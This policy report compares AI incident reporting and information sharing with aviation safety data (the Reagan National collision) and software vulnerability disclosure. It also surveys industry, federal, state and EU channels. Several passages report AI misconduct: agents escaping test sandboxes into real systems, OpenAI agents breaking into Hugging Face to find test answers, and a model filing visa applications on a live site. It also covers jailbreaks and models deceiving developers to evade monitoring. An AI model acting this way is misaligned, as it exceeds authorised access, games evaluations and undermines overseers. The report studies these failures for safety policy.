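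After a near collision in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport had formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB found no record of the proposal or of any reply.

The group later used automated radar reports to identify three places where a collision was most likely, including the one where the aircraft eventually collided. It asked the FAA to mark them as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA's chart office rejected the proposal because its specifications reserved that term for hazards on the ground.

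ASIAS also had the data to find the problem, but its analysts were using a measure that did not work near the ground. An airliner's collision-avoidance system first warns the crew about nearby traffic, then issues instructions to climb or descend if the danger grows. During a descent, it withholds these instructions below 900 feet because there would be too many false alarms. The analysts used the instructions to look for risky areas, so they found some risk near two bridges farther from the runway but could not detect the encounters closest to it. About half the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record the earlier traffic warnings for analysis.

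By this measure, Washington looked safer than average. Crews there received 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, which ranked the airport 114th of 257. The rate accounted for the number of flights but was still misleading, because it left out the most dangerous events. An AI pool could make the same mistake if it counted only the failures that developers' automatic monitors caught.

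The FAA also had a program that searched radar data for risky encounters. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it flagged 874 near the airport. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. The NTSB found that the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Pilots could legally keep apart by sight, so an encounter could be dangerous even if no one had broken a rule. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", which also made it hard to compare airports or notice a trend.

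PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its data every month, but the figures arrived three to six months late and did not include the radar data. PSA saw no unusual risk of a collision with helicopters. The Army was not a member. Its pilots had filed no near-miss reports about the area, and it did not analyse flight data from its helicopters because a programme to do so had never received funding. Such data might have shown that helicopters often flew too high. On the stretch of Route 4 where the collision occurred, 260 of 523 helicopter flights exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

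Nobody routinely told helicopter operators when one of their aircraft had set off a warning in an airliner's cockpit. When one operator learned of such warnings during the investigation, it changed its procedures. This is only one case, but it suggests that passing on individual events can prompt changes that industry-wide averages cannot.

Some problems may have gone unreported because staff were afraid to raise them. A former safety specialist at the airport's control tower told the NTSB that managers discouraged reporting because it made the tower "look bad", and that raising concerns led to retaliation. Other controllers said they felt comfortable using the voluntary programme. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's air traffic managers had failed to encourage open communication.

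The NTSB listed among the probable causes of the accident the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations, but listed poor data sharing only as a contributing factor. That ranking seems right, because the FAA already had nearly all the relevant data and a specific proposal for what to do. More sharing would mainly have helped the Army and other helicopter operators, which could have changed their own procedures without waiting for the FAA.

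In March 2025, the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts. The FAA says it has also used AI tools to look for similar places elsewhere, and it has announced a new office to coordinate safety work across the agency. The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter, publish a database of these events and promptly notify everyone involved in one. A bill from the House Transportation Committee (2026) has sections on the definition and the notices.

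The NTSB has called the FAA's response to its recommendations inadequate, according to the German article *NTSB stuft FAA-Reaktion auf Sicherheitsempfehlungen nach Reagan-Kollision als unzureichend ein*. *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, November 2026) reported that a National Academies expert review found that hazardous gaps remained near Reagan National Airport. These included an unresolved conflict over the altitudes of helicopter routes, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026).

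## How does cybersecurity coordinate reports of software flaws?

Someone who finds a software flaw can publish it, which gives them more leverage than the controllers who wanted to move the helicopter route near Washington and could do little when nobody acted on their proposal. Publication lets attackers and customers read about the flaw on the same day, so software companies would rather hear about it first. Over several decades, companies and finders have settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the flaw is reported privately and then published.

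### From finder to fix

Suppose a researcher discovers that a doctored photo can take over any phone that uses a certain image library, and that several phone makers include it in their products. The researcher can report the flaw to the library's developers. If they don't answer, or if so many companies are involved that the case is hard to manage, the researcher can ask the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University for help.

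CERT/CC checks the report and may turn it down even if it is correct, for example because the flaw is minor or staff are short of time. If it takes the case, it contacts the library's developers and plans to publish the flaw about 45 days later. Until then the flaw is under embargo, which means it is kept from the public while it is being fixed. The developers write a patch, and CERT/CC helps them test it and warns the phone makers, who ideally receive the patch before publication. A week or two before publication, CERT/CC sends a draft of its public advisory to the developers and the researcher for comment.

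The flaw also gets a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, so a hospital and an antivirus company can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then publishes its own entry, and its analysts may add a severity score and a list of affected products.

Rivals can learn of the flaw during the embargo. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC may tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including companies whose products are not vulnerable. It may also warn operators of critical infrastructure if it thinks they are at risk.

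### Who assigns the numbers

MITRE, which also analyses the airlines' pooled data, runs the CVE Program with US government funding that nearly ran out in 2025. The program lets hundreds of organisations assign CVE numbers to software flaws themselves. These organisations include competing software companies, open-source projects, security researchers and national response teams.

Each numbering authority has an approved scope under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). A software company usually covers its own products, while a research firm might cover flaws it finds in products outside any other authority's scope. Organisations called Roots recruit and supervise the numbering authorities. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, became a Root for European bodies in November 2025. It now hopes to join MITRE and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security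 Agency (CISA) at the top level, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program*.

A company that assigns numbers to flaws in its own software has a reason to overlook some. The rules give it the first chance to assign a number, but it loses that right if it imposes obstructive conditions, such as a demand for silence. If the company declines, CERT/CC can assign a number in the cases it coordinates. A finder can also apply to MITRE, which accepts requests when the company is unwilling to assign a number or can't be reached.

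Under the rules, if a supplier says its product has a vulnerability, other numbering organisations should agree, but its denial does not settle the matter. The supplier can dispute the record after publication. The program's board can remove an organisation that seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules.

### What stops a vendor from sitting on a report

The pressure on companies to fix flaws comes mainly from deadlines for publishing them, since assigning a flaw a number does not force a company to fix it. Finders and coordinators set these deadlines in advance and apply them whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC's deadline is normally 45 days, though it may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard.

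Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, gives a company 90 days to patch a flaw. Under its *90+30 policy*, if the company releases a patch in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install it. If the company fixes the flaw on day 47, Project Zero publishes on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero normally publishes then, although it may allow another 14 days if a patch is nearly ready. If attackers are exploiting the flaw, the company has seven days to patch it instead of 90.

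Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced its reports within about a week of sending them. It names the company, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). In early November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed several reports sent to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Apple competes directly with Google and would probably be less willing to accept this if Google did not apply the same deadline to everyone.

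Publishing an unpatched flaw can help attackers. CERT/CC defends the practice by arguing that other people often find and publish the same flaw anyway, and that researchers who see no reliable route to disclosure may publish at once to force the company to act. This seems right for flaws that outsiders can find, but it is less convincing when only the company could have found the problem, as when an AI developer sees something odd in its internal tests.

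Governments also encourage companies to make reporting easier. In guidance published in July 2026, CISA and four foreign partners asked software makers to state publicly how researchers can submit, test and track reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

### Meltdown and Spectre

The procedure becomes much harder when rivals share a flaw. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results but leaves traces in its fast memory, and a malicious program can use those traces to work out passwords and other secrets. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks exploited this. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's chips, while Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm.

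Google's Project Zero told the three chip companies on 1 June 2017. Several other teams found one or both flaws independently over the following months. Much of the protection had to come from operating systems and cloud providers, so Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and some Linux developers also prepared updates in secret. Google's usual 90-day deadline expired at the end of August, but Google extended it, eventually to 9 January 2018.

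Many others heard late or not at all. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, learned of the flaws only in late December, and the developers of OpenBSD, a similar system, got no warning. Smaller cloud companies had to improvise after the news broke. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the US government because it saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. CERT/CC, whose job is to coordinate such cases, learned of them at the same time as the public. In its first advisory, it told people to replace their processors, but it soon advised them to install updates instead.

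Even companies that knew about a flaw could not always work together on a fix. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said in 2018 that Intel had kept the companies that distribute Linux apart from one another, so each worked on its own fix for Spectre.

The secret leaked because Linux developers discuss their code in public. From late October, outsiders could see them rushing through a large change that slowed computers down, with no convincing explanation. On 26 December, an AMD engineer asked them to exempt AMD's chips because these did not allow "speculative references" to protected memory. Experts could tell from this roughly where to look. The Register, a technology news site, reported a serious flaw in Intel's chips on 2 January, and the companies went public the next day, six days earlier than planned.

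An embargo of this size and length was always likely to fail. Suppose, using an invented rate, that each organisation that knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in any month. The chance of a leak is then about 26% within three months if ten organisations know, and 97% within seven months if 50 do. This risk is why a coordinator can't tell everybody, but it can choose whom to tell based on who needs to act, instead of leaving the choice to the company with the most to lose. In 2019, Linux developers adopted a standing procedure for secret hardware flaws that lets engineers from competing companies work on a fix together.

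### Sharing news of attacks

Companies use separate channels to warn each other about attackers. A bank that notices a break-in might share a clue, known as an indicator, such as the address of the server the attackers used, so that other banks can block it. Many industries exchange indicators through their Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), and US financial companies set up one of the first in 1999. Members commonly label what they send with a colour that shows how far recipients may pass it on, from red for named individuals to clear for the public.

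In 2016, the US government started Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes cyber threat indicators between computers without waiting for anyone to read them. Congress had encouraged such sharing in a 2015 law. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reviewed the service in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS OIG, 2025).

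| Year | Participating organisations | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of items shared fell in 2022 largely because one federal agency, which had shared about nine million, stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 because of one security company, which supplied 89% of the items in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that company, the total would have been about two million at most. A pool with six AI developers would be even more vulnerable to one member leaving.

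The inspector general blamed inadequate outreach for the failure to add members. Only 10 of the 135 participants approached replied. Those who gave their views said they found the service useful, but satisfied members may have been more likely to reply. The service cost about $1 million a month to run, and in 2025 CISA had still not decided on the service's long-term future.

The decline is discouraging for AI because indicators are about the easiest thing to share. An indicator describes an attacker and need not reveal any failing by the organisation that reports it. A developer's report that its own model misbehaved is more embarrassing and takes longer to write.

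### Europe's reporting duties

The US service relies on volunteers. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and severe security incidents, such as a break-in that could let attackers plant malicious code in a product. The time limit for reporting starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the vulnerability or incident.

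| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The Act does not require companies to report flaws that nobody has exploited, so an ordinary embargo can continue without government involvement. China's broader rule requires vendors to tell the government about flaws within two days.

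A manufacturer files each report once, on a platform that ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA and to the national response team in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its security decisions. That team must pass it without delay to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold.

The national team may delay this step if the risks of spreading the information outweigh the benefits and restrictions on handling would not be enough. At least one further condition must hold, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026):

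- The manufacturer expects to have a fix or other protection ready within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough information for someone to build an attack.
- The team can tell its counterparts enough to protect people without sending the full report.
- The team is acting as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure that is still under way.

The team may also withhold a report from a particular country if it has good reason to doubt that country's ability to keep it confidential, for example after a security breach there. The team must tell ENISA why it is delaying and when it expects to share the report.

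ENISA normally receives every report in full. In rare cases it gets only a summary, such as when a manufacturer indicates that wider sharing would harm the essential interests of the country concerned. ENISA can then recommend sharing the full report with the other teams if it sees a risk to the whole EU market, but it cannot order this.

Wei and Heim favour separate systems for learning and for holding companies to account, but the EU has partly combined them. National teams must give market regulators the information they need to enforce the Act. The Act's only protection for reporters is that notifying does not in itself increase their liability, so a manufacturer could presumably still face penalties for the weakness it reported.

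The platform is still basic. Companies must fill in a form by hand, and the service does not yet accept voluntary reports, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026. The Act allows anyone to report near misses voluntarily, so the platform lacks the part of the system most relevant to learning. The Act's fines appear to apply only from December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery. It is too early to know how many manufacturers are complying.

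### More reports than people can handle

The number of flaws submitted to the National Vulnerability Database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs it (NIST (2026)). In the first three months of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Analysts fell behind even though they added details to almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year.

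In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now prioritises flaws that could do the most widespread harm, including any that attackers are known to exploit. It lists the rest without analysing them, unless a user asks and staff have time. It also set aside most of the backlog that had built up since early 2024. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," said Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

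The number of CVE records can rise without software getting worse. FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast about 43,757 new records for 2026, and *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) raised the estimate to 65,632. The update attributes the excess almost entirely to two organisations, GitHub and VulnCheck, which began assigning many more CVE numbers. By its own figures, however, they account for about 4,300 of the 6,420 unexpected records, which leaves a third unexplained.

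AI may explain some of the remainder, since it makes flaws much easier to find. Anthropic and Mozilla reported in March 2026 that a Claude model had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Google's AI bug-finder, Big Sleep, now follows the same disclosure policy as Project Zero. Nobody has published a reliable count of AI-found flaws across the CVE list, because records don't have to state how a flaw was found.

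An AI pool could face the same strain. If automated monitors file the reports, the number of reports could grow far faster than the number of staff who read them.

### How far the comparison goes

Much of this would also apply to a prompt that reliably gets several companies' models to give dangerous instructions. The finder could tell a coordinator, who would warn the other developers under embargo and set a publication date. Developers might respond faster than software makers, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, whereas phone makers have to wait for users to install an update. The company can't do this for copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

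An AI agent's tendency to delete too many files, for example, is harder to handle than most software flaws, beginning with verification. CERT/CC tries to verify a report before it contacts the company, and with most software flaws, the right input produces the failure nearly every time. If an AI agent misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 runs, a coordinator who tries the task 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong and might reject an accurate report.

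It is also harder to tell whether a fix to an AI model has worked. An engineer who patches the image library can reopen the doctored photo and see that the attack fails. But suppose retraining halves the agent's rate of misbehaviour, from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 2,000. Even if the developer knows the original rate exactly, it needs about 20,000 new runs for an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the rate has fallen. Retraining may also have introduced another fault that those runs do not test for.

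The CVE Program's rules for numbering software flaws fit AI problems poorly. The program mainly records weaknesses that someone can exploit, but an AI agent may delete credentials with no attacker involved. Its members decide whether two problems deserve separate numbers by considering whether engineers could fix one without the other, but developers often can't know this about two behaviors of the same model. The rules also advise against counting most ways around an "inherently imperfect" detection method as vulnerabilities, which could exclude many prompts that get past a model's safety filter.

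Spectre may be a better guide for an AI pool than an ordinary bug, because developers can reduce some AI behaviour but not eliminate it. Spectre came from design choices that made processors fast. No single patch removed it, and researchers kept finding variants for years. Companies reduced the risk with a series of partial measures, some of which slowed computers down, but they still had to choose a day to tell the public. An AI pool would also have to decide when to disclose behaviour that can't be eliminated. An embargo that lasts until the problem is fixed might never end, so a fixed deadline like CERT/CC's would suit such cases better.

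## Which channels for sharing observations about AI models exist?

Developers have a patchwork of company agreements, government requests, laws and public databases, most of them less than two years old. AI does not yet have an equivalent of VigiBase or the airlines' pool.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions for the purpose of learning. Incident reporting runs one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition. The Forum argues that near misses and odd signals usually belong in voluntary sharing, because a legal duty broad enough to cover them would produce so many reports that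 the serious cases would be hard to find. The Forum's members would have to report, so they benefit from narrow duties, but Wei and Heim reached a similar view about keeping learning separate from accountability.

One way to test each channel is to ask whether it would accept a report of a coding agent deleting the only copy of a user's credentials. Nobody is hurt, no attacker is involved and the damage stays within one customer's system, but several developers may each have seen this happen once.

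### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about certain risks. The companies now sharing under it are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes what they may share:

- Vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) or data that someone has planted to corrupt a model's training.
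- Threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- Capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The published terms set no reporting deadline and do not require members to report any event. Only members receive the information, so SpaceX and the Chinese developers do not get it directly.

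Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. A company that hears of a new jailbreak can add it to its tests or write training examples that teach its own model to refuse. It can't use the material to improve its product in other ways. Airlines accept a similar limit on their pooled data.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might type. Three months later, the Forum said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

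Neither account gives figures like those available for NASA's aviation reports and the US government's cyber threat service, so nobody outside the Forum can tell whether six companies are sharing or one is doing nearly all of it.

The agreement suits attacks on models better than faults in them. A member could report the deleted credentials under its terms, as a weakness that compromises a model's "intended functionality". But the Forum's examples of weaknesses all involve somebody attacking or tricking the model, and its "capabilities of concern" are those that could cause large-scale harm. An engineer who reads those terms would probably not think to report a botched cleanup. The Forum defends the narrow scope because it brings together the teams who work on a given risk and spares them irrelevant material. That is a reasonable way to start, but it means the one channel that already connects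 the largest US developers has no obvious place for reports of small failures.

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models. The copier sends a model a great many prompts and trains another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. A company sees only the traffic on its own service, so a copier that spreads its requests over three services might look unremarkable on each. If one company identifies the accounts or the pattern of requests, the others can look for them too.

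As with the indicators that banks exchange, the company that reports copying is the victim, and every member has a commercial reason to stop it. Sharing these reports is therefore weak evidence that the companies would tell each other about their own models' misbehaviour.

The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and is exploring what it could share with governments.

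### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

A second industry scheme would cover more kinds of organisation and more kinds of failure. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat were among the contributors, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The draft is meant for companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as developers. Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control.

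Members would have to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, a company could not avoid reporting by claiming that its model mistook a real system for a simulation.

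If an agent left a test network and logged in to a stranger's server, the developer would first tell the server's owner, as soon as possible, and would keep the prompts, the record of the agent's actions and the permissions it held. The developer would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account of the facts within 30 days, and report on what it had fixed within 90 days. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a company would also have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible exposure of their data.

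SAFE's analysts would then compare the report with others. If four companies' agents had escaped through the same misconfigured gateway, SAFE could publish a test for that gateway, a rule for detecting the escape or a safer configuration. Another developer could use any of these without knowing which companies had reported the problem.

Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system. He compared the harness, the software that surrounds a model and can see everything the agent does, to a flight recorder. Unlike NASA's system, SAFE would take reports from companies instead of individuals and expect many of them to publish an account within 30 days, which is closer to the preliminary report the NTSB issues after a crash. This duty is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company that expects a lawsuit could probably invoke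 one of these.

In August 2026, SAFE was a request for comments, not a working exchange, so it had no reports to analyse. Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance. SAFE might learn a good deal from companies that use AI agents and from companies that agents have broken into, but it would miss what two of the most important developers see in their own tests.

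The deletion of the credentials would probably fall outside SAFE's main triggers, because the agent had permission to work in the folder, did not enter anyone else's system and revealed nothing confidential. It might still count as a near miss, depending on how SAFE's final text defines the term.

### Telling the US government

In summer 2026, several developers' models broke out of test environments and into real organisations' systems. On 16 October, three US agencies responded with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). "Super intelligence" (SI) in the full title is the US administration's official term for AI. The guidance contains ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and the last three concern what to do with the news of an incident:

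- Practice 8: coordinate with affected parties.
- Practice 9: notify government.
- Practice 10: share information publicly.

Developers can choose whether to follow any of this advice. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed so far on securing the environments in which developers test models.

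The guidance applies when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is affected. It also covers near misses. The deleted credentials could therefore qualify if the developer considers the deletion significant. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance creates channels for sharing both incidents and near misses with all three agencies.

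No practice is specifically for telling other developers. If an AI agent entered a rival's system, that rival would hear about the incident as an affected party. Other rivals would depend on a public account or on an agency that decided to pass the lesson on.

In October 2026, the White House's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. The statement came after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. When the task force formally met for the first time a few days later, it asked Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, to work out how developers should report incidents such as hacks and breaches.

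Hoefer notes that the task force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a person makes the model misbehave, while the key practices focus on agents that cross a boundary without being told to. An event could easily belong in one channel, both or neither. Without a settled process, a developer also has to work out when "immediately" begins, since engineers may spend weeks deciding whether a strange log entry was an incident.

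The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, consists of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

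These deadlines concern how each company supervises itself. An auditor might find observations that a company had failed to report, and an auditor working for several developers might notice the same fault at two of them. But auditors normally owe each client confidentiality, so the auditor could warn the second developer only if the parties had agreed in advance on how to do so. The Accord and the Forum each include six companies, but Nvidia and SpaceX belong only to the Accord, and Amazon and Microsoft only to the Forum.

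NIST began studying the subject before the summer's break-ins. On 14 May 2026, it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities, where the Frontier Model Forum presented its distinction between sharing and reporting. NIST published the findings as Internal Report 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes information sharing, evidence collection and an update to the agency's general guide to cybersecurity incidents.

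The list also includes the more basic problem of how to divide responsibility among the company that trains a model, the company that builds a product on it and the customer who uses the product. When a coding agent deletes credentials, the customer notices the loss, the product's maker has the settings and the log, and the model's developer may not know it happened. If each expects another to report the incident, no channel receives a report.

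### Reports required by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The duty applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company that built an equally capable model with less computation would not have to report incidents.

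The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm also counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer need not report this deception if it occurred in a test designed to bring it out.

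The case of the deleted credentials meets none of these conditions, and most near misses wouldn't either. Suppose agents at several companies issue a dangerous command 500 times and other safeguards block it 499 times. The state would receive at most one report, and only if the command that wasn't blocked hurt someone.

The Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to other parts of the state government and to federal agencies, but the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary with anonymised, combined information about the incidents. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Competitors do not see these summaries, but the state may learn about some dangers before an incident happens.

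New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and publish its own annual report.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, which no other state required when Illinois passed it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits might help a state agency learn about incidents that a company has decided not to report, which are hard to discover whatever the reporting deadline.

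The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

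The Act says only that companies must report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply, and it sets deadlines for the first report:

| What the model contributed to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
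| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies that sign the code then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of doing so. The reports should cover the chain of events, the probable cause and any related pattern the company has noticed, including data on near misses. This is a sensible way to collect data on near misses, but it works only after a serious incident. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, though the Act's own duties still apply to the company.

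The deadlines would overlap in a severe case. Suppose every rule applies, and a large developer learns on 1 March 2027 that its model has broken into a hospital's computers and that a patient died as a result. The White House would expect to be told immediately. New York's deadline would be 4 March, and SAFE's would be 5 March if the exchange were running and the developer had joined. The AI Office would need a first report on the break-in by 6 March, and California would need its report by 16 March. Engineers would spend part of the first week describing the same facts in several ways. None of the laws would require the developer, or the officials who received the reports, to warn other developers whose models might do the same thing.

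### The public record

Two public databases record AI failures whether or not developers report them. Anyone can submit a published account of a failure to one of them, the AI Incident Database. Its editors check the submission, group accounts of the same event and give the event a number, such as 1152 for the Replit case.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news articles from around the world, picks out those about harm from AI and groups them by event. The monitor separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm.

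Neither database sets a deadline, and any developer can read both. They could include the case of the deleted credentials if the user complained in public and somebody wrote about it. They will miss most of what developers see in internal tests, and their counts rise and fall with how much journalists write about AI, much as reports of vaccine side effects surged during the pandemic. News stories also tend to leave out the product's settings and the wording of the user's request, which mattered a lot in Qu and colleagues' tests, so an engineer may not learn enough to reproduce the failure.

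### Which channels reach other developers

| Channel | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Time limit | Who else learns | Status and known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member firms, to each other | None; three categories allowed | None published | Nobody outside, apart from published guidance | Running since 2025; no counts |
| SAFE | Members, to the exchange | Unauthorised access, data breach, some near misses | 4 business days | Affected parties; the public after 30 days in many cases | Draft, August 2026 |
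| US key practices | Developers, to NIST, NSA and CISA | Agent breaks its operator's limits, or nearly does | Voluntary | Affected parties and the public | Issued October 2026 |
| White House task force | Developers, to federal officials | Incidents involving their models | "Immediately" | Up to the officials | Process ordered October 2026 |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors examine six companies | None; continuing supervision | Auditors by 31 December 2026 | No set route to rivals | Control standards due January 2027 |
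| California SB 53 | Developers, to the emergency office | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days | Public, through an annual summary | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, to the state | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours in New York | Public, through New York's annual report | Both start January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers, to the AI Office | Serious harm or breach | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | Enforceable since August 2026 |
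| AI Incident Database, OECD monitor | The public and news-scanning software | Published accounts | None | Everyone | Over 1,100 numbered incidents in the first by July 2025 |

The Frontier Model Forum is the only working channel through which developers share confidential findings directly with each other. It covers six companies and mainly handles findings about attacks and dangerous capabilities. Developers can also learn about rivals' models from the two public databases, but these contain only information that is already public. SAFE would add a channel for sharing lessons from break-ins if it opens and the leading developers join.

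Reports to the White House, the three federal agencies, the states and the AI Office stay within government unless an official passes them on or the developer publishes its own account. The annual summaries in California and New York are a partial exception, but a developer could wait most of a year for a warning about a rival's model, and the rival may have replaced the model by then. Because there are so few large developers, a summary that hides who reported may have to omit details an engineer would need to find the fault.

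## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about those channels?

In 2026, AI models under test at several leading developers entered real organisations' computer systems. Other developers learned of these failures mainly through blog posts and the press. GovAI, an AI policy institute, reported in its September brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of the cases only from independent researchers, government testers, the developers and the companies that the developers' agents had broken into.

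### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that should have had no open internet access. Agents running on these models got out through a server that supplied software packages. They looked for the answers to the test on Hugging Face and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

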